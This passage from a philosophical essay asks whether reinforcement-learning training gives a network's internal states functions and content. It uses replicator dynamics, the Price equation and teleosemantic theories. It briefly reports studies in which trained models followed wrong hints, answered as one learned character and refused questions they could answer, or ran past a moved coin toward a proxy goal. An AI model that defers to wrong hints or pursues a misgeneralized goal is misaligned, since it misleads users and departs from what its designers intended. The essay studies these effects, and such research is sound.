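where *R* is the average reward over all the policies. A policy's share grows when it earns more than average. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, connect this equation with natural policy gradients, which measure the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of how much it changes the weights. The more common "plain" policy gradient has an extra factor of *w*ᵢ that slows down learning about rarely used options.

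Suppose the lamp is always over the coin's door. The agent follows the lamp in 20 per cent of episodes and picks a door at random in the rest, which earns 0.5 on average. Then *R* = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the shares change at these rates:

| Policy | Share | Reward | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lamp | 0.2 | 1 | +0.08 | +0.026 |
| Choose at random | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.026 |

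If we apply the replicator rates for a time of 0.1, the share of lamp-following rises to 0.208 and the share of random choice falls to 0.792, so ω is 1.04 for lamp-following and 0.99 for random choice. Scoring lamp-following as 1 and random choice as 0, the covariance in the Price equation is 0.2 × 1.04 − 0.2 = 0.008, which equals the increase in lamp-following's share. If the replicator equation continues to hold, the agent will follow the lamp half the time by about *t* = 2.8 and 90 per cent of the time by about *t* = 7.2.

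The plain gradient can differ more from natural selection when there are more options. Take three policies with shares of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30 and rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. Under the replicator equation, the best policy's share rises from the start, at a rate of 0.0215, but under the plain gradient it initially falls, at a rate of about 0.001, because the second-best policy is much more common and gains so quickly. A feature may therefore survive training because of the reward it earns, even if it doesn't become more common at every step.

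The Price equation follows from the definition of an average, so it also describes the average hardness of rocks on a beach. Training is bound to fit it, so the fit is no evidence that training creates functions. The replicator equation is more informative because it does not hold for every process.

Covariance with reward doesn't show that an internal state has a function either. Soubki and colleagues recall that Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, bred for tameness, also developed floppy ears and spotted coats. Floppy ears became common even though they didn't help any fox get chosen for breeding. Soubki and colleagues call it "trait hitchhiking" when a trait that a reward doesn't explicitly target spreads in this way.

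One of their experiments is a real version of the lamp and the coin. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and added a hint from another person to each question. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were correct 75 or 90 per cent of the time, two of the three training runs at each level produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. This happened in one of three runs at 50 per cent, and in none at 10 or 25 per cent. But following a hint is more like following the lamp than like having floppy ears, because it often produced the answer that earned the reward. On Garson's definition, it could have the function of producing correct answers. The Price equation does not distinguish this kind of trait from one like floppy ears.

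### One set of weights

An obvious objection is that none of this is selection. Natural selection works on many organisms, some of which die without offspring, whereas training repeatedly adjusts the weights of one network, and an algorithm calculates the direction of each adjustment.

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank 2025) offers a mathematical reply. As the variants in a population become increasingly alike, the equation for their average turns into an equation for a single set of parameters, in which the slope of performance replaces the comparison between variants. The same mathematics therefore describes learning with or without a population. This makes the analogy closer, but it doesn't answer Garson's claim that functions require actual competitors.

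Competing policies can exist inside one network. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a language model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. They then used reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions. One policy had replaced the other within a single set of weights, although here the researchers had deliberately created both.

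The competitors are harder to identify in an ordinary network. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, draws on a proposal to treat them as "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI that influence its actions and can gain or lose influence during training. S and its link to the left door would be a small example. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a quantitative framework for such changes, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more common.

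Training an agent in varied environments could help resolve an ambiguity in Millikan's theory, which made it hard to tell whether a state means "the coin is on the left" or "the left door gives a reward of 1". If some training environments rewarded coins and others rewarded gems, a state that tracked whichever door gave the reward would be useful in all of them. Its training history would then support the interpretation about reward.

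Selection can also act on populations of whole networks. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models selection among training recipes, some of which become more common because the models they produce do better. The competitors are as separate as organisms. But selection at this level explains why people use one recipe rather than another, and a further argument would be needed to show that it gives a function to one state in one network.

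### When the lamp and the coin never come apart

Suppose again that the lamp is always over the coin's door. One program rewards an agent for opening the door with the coin, and another rewards an agent for opening the door under the lamp. We start two agents with the same weights and random numbers and train one on each program. They receive the same reward at every step, so they get the same updates and finish with identical weights.

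The equations can't explain why the reward is *for* the coin in one case and for the lamp in the other, because every quantity in them is the same for both agents. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection by how often each action earns a reward in each situation, and notes that this frequency leaves out who evaluates the action and by what criteria.

The natural answer is that the programs would have given different rewards if the lamp and the coin had separated. The two never separated, but explanations often depend on what would have happened. For example, a key opens a lock because of its shape, even if every key of that shape happens to be brass.

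The answer does make content depend on details that seem unimportant. A programmer who knew that the lamp and the coin would always coincide might store one number for both and reward the agent for matching it. Nothing in the program would then make this a reward for the coin rather than the lamp.

Under Millikan's theory, the two agents' states differ in content because different conditions explain their successes. They should also differ under Dretske's later theory, because learning gave S control for a different reason in each agent. His strict definition no longer rules out the coin's position as content, since S now makes both the lamp's position and the coin's certain. Success semantics can assign the states different contents only if the reward defines success, since the agents would do the same things in every situation. Dennett would also treat the agents alike while their weights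 are frozen. If training continued and the lamp and the coin separated, one agent would learn to pursue the coin and the other would keep following the lamp, so he could then attribute different beliefs to them.

### The agent that went right

In a 2022 experiment resembling this case, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it earned reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end.

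Unlike the lamp-and-coin agent, this one could see the coin, so it could have learned either to go to the coin or to go right, and both would have earned the same reward in training. For a simplified model with fixed policies and a plain policy gradient, Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two policies are equally good and better than the average, the ratio between them shifts further towards the one that starts out more common. Under the replicator equation, the ratio would stay the same. The reward doesn't favour either policy in either case, so the outcome depends on what the network learns more easily or already tends to do.

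On Millikan's theory, the state that sent the CoinRun agent right could mean that the coin was to the right, in which case it became false when the researchers moved the coin. On Dennett's view, an agent with frozen weights that runs past a visible coin is easier to predict if we assume it wants to reach the end of the level. On Butlin's account, the agent's goal comes from its history of reward, so running past the coin is a failure by the agent's own standard. An account on which functions and goals come from history has to allow that an agent can fail at something it shows no sign of trying to do, which seems odd.

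Sokoban's reward scheme raises another problem, because it pays for two things that can conflict. The agent gets 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. Suppose a greedy policy always places three boxes but traps the fourth, which earns 3 points. A careful policy finishes the level with probability *p*, which earns 14, and otherwise places two boxes. Ignoring the penalty for time, the careful policy is better on average if

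14*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 3, or *p* > 1/12

Early in training, when careful play rarely works, the updates would favour the greedy policy, and later they would favour the careful one. A state that makes a push more likely might therefore persist at first because the push put a box on a target, and later because the push was part of a solution. If functions depend on the whole of training, the state has both functions. If only recent training counts, the state's content may have changed during training, perhaps without any sudden change in the network.

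### Training without reward

The agent's reward depended on the coin's location, which the agent couldn't observe. Othello-GPT's training signal depended only on the next move in a list of moves, so a teleosemantic theory may imply that its states represent only which moves tend to occur together. Mallory reached a similar conclusion about word embeddings.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses a version of this worry about language models. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a clever octopus taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages passing between two people on separate islands. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts but seems to have no way to think about them.

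Williams considers whether a network's states could be about the world because relations among them mirror relations among things in it. Such mirroring is common, so the system must also exploit it in a way that explains its success at some task. A network's states may also mirror one structure only because that structure mirrors a second, and the second structure may explain more directly what the network does. For example, the relations among colour words in a text might resemble the relations among colours, while the model's success might depend only on the words.

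For Othello-GPT, the two structures are the board and the statistics of the move lists. The statistics of particular lists can't explain much of its success on random games. There are about 24.6 million legal lists of ten moves, more than the 20 million games in its training data, and the number grows rapidly with length, so most lists from later in a game are new to the network. This strengthens the case for explaining its success by the board, which determines the legal moves even after a list that wasn't in training. We could describe the board as a more abstract fact about the lists, but then the two explanations hardly conflict.

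This reply is harder to extend to language, because a text about coconuts can be true, false or fictional, whereas the rules and moves of an Othello game determine the board. Williams's account also needs something that determines what a system's task is. For a network, the training signal is an obvious candidate, so an account based on mirroring may still depend on how training gives states their functions.

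### Functions from design and use

People's intentions are another possible source of function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that what people design, deploy or use a system to do determines its function. This easily gives the two identical agents different functions if one designer wanted an agent that gets coins and the other wanted one that follows lamps.

But designers don't always want what they reward. Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded correct answers, but they built their model to demonstrate a failure in which training on one set of questions ruins performance on another. If their intentions determine the model's function, it functions correctly when it refuses a B question, whereas if the reward does, the refusal is at best a side effect. The two accounts therefore differ on what counts as an error, and a probe that decodes the model's choice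 of character would not show which is right.

Deployment can also involve selection more literally. *Alignment by Socialization* describes customers who give the next job to the instance of a model that completed the last one, and platforms that cut off an instance for breaking a rule. Training can work similarly, running many instances and carrying only the successful ones into the next round. Suppose people copy the hand-built lamp-and-coin agent because it finds coins, and delete programs that don't. Its later copies would then meet even Millikan's copying requirement, although the agent never learned anything. Swampman's descendants could acquire functions in much the same way.

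Deployment may favour a different effect than training did. If people keep copying the trained agent because it shows them where the lamp is, S gains a function connected with the lamp, while its earlier history connects it with the coin. Garson allows for such conflicts in the brain, and suggests that drug addiction may be a malfunction by the standard of natural selection but functional by the standard of selection among neural structures. If training and deployment conflicted in this way, we would have to specify which process we mean before asking whether S is false.

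### How the four theories answer

The theories differ over which of these sources can fix a state's function, and so its content:

| Theory | Training on reward | Training on prediction | Designers' intentions | Selection in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1988) | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless it involves learning |
| Millikan | Yes, if training is a kind of selection | Yes, on the same condition | Indirectly, through derived functions | Yes |
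| Success semantics | No, unless reward defines success | No | No, unless a user's desires define success | No |
| Dennett | It supports an interpretation | It supports an interpretation | They support an interpretation | It supports an interpretation |

For Dretske, reward matters because it can lead learning to recruit an indicator. The correct answers in supervised learning can do this too, so his theory gives reward no special role.

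Millikan's theory depends the most on whether training is a form of selection. If we accept Garson's amendment, there is a good case that training selects among an agent's dispositions to act, and a weaker case that it selects among single connections. Without the amendment, trained states would have to get their functions from the purpose of the training program.

Success semantics does not officially appeal to functions, but it needs a standard of success. For an agent with no recognisable desires, it is hard to find a standard other than the training reward.

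Dennett would consult the reward scheme for the same reason he would ask where a two-bitser's owners had installed it. The reward scheme is good evidence about how to interpret the agent, but it need not settle the interpretation if the agent's later use suggests a different one.
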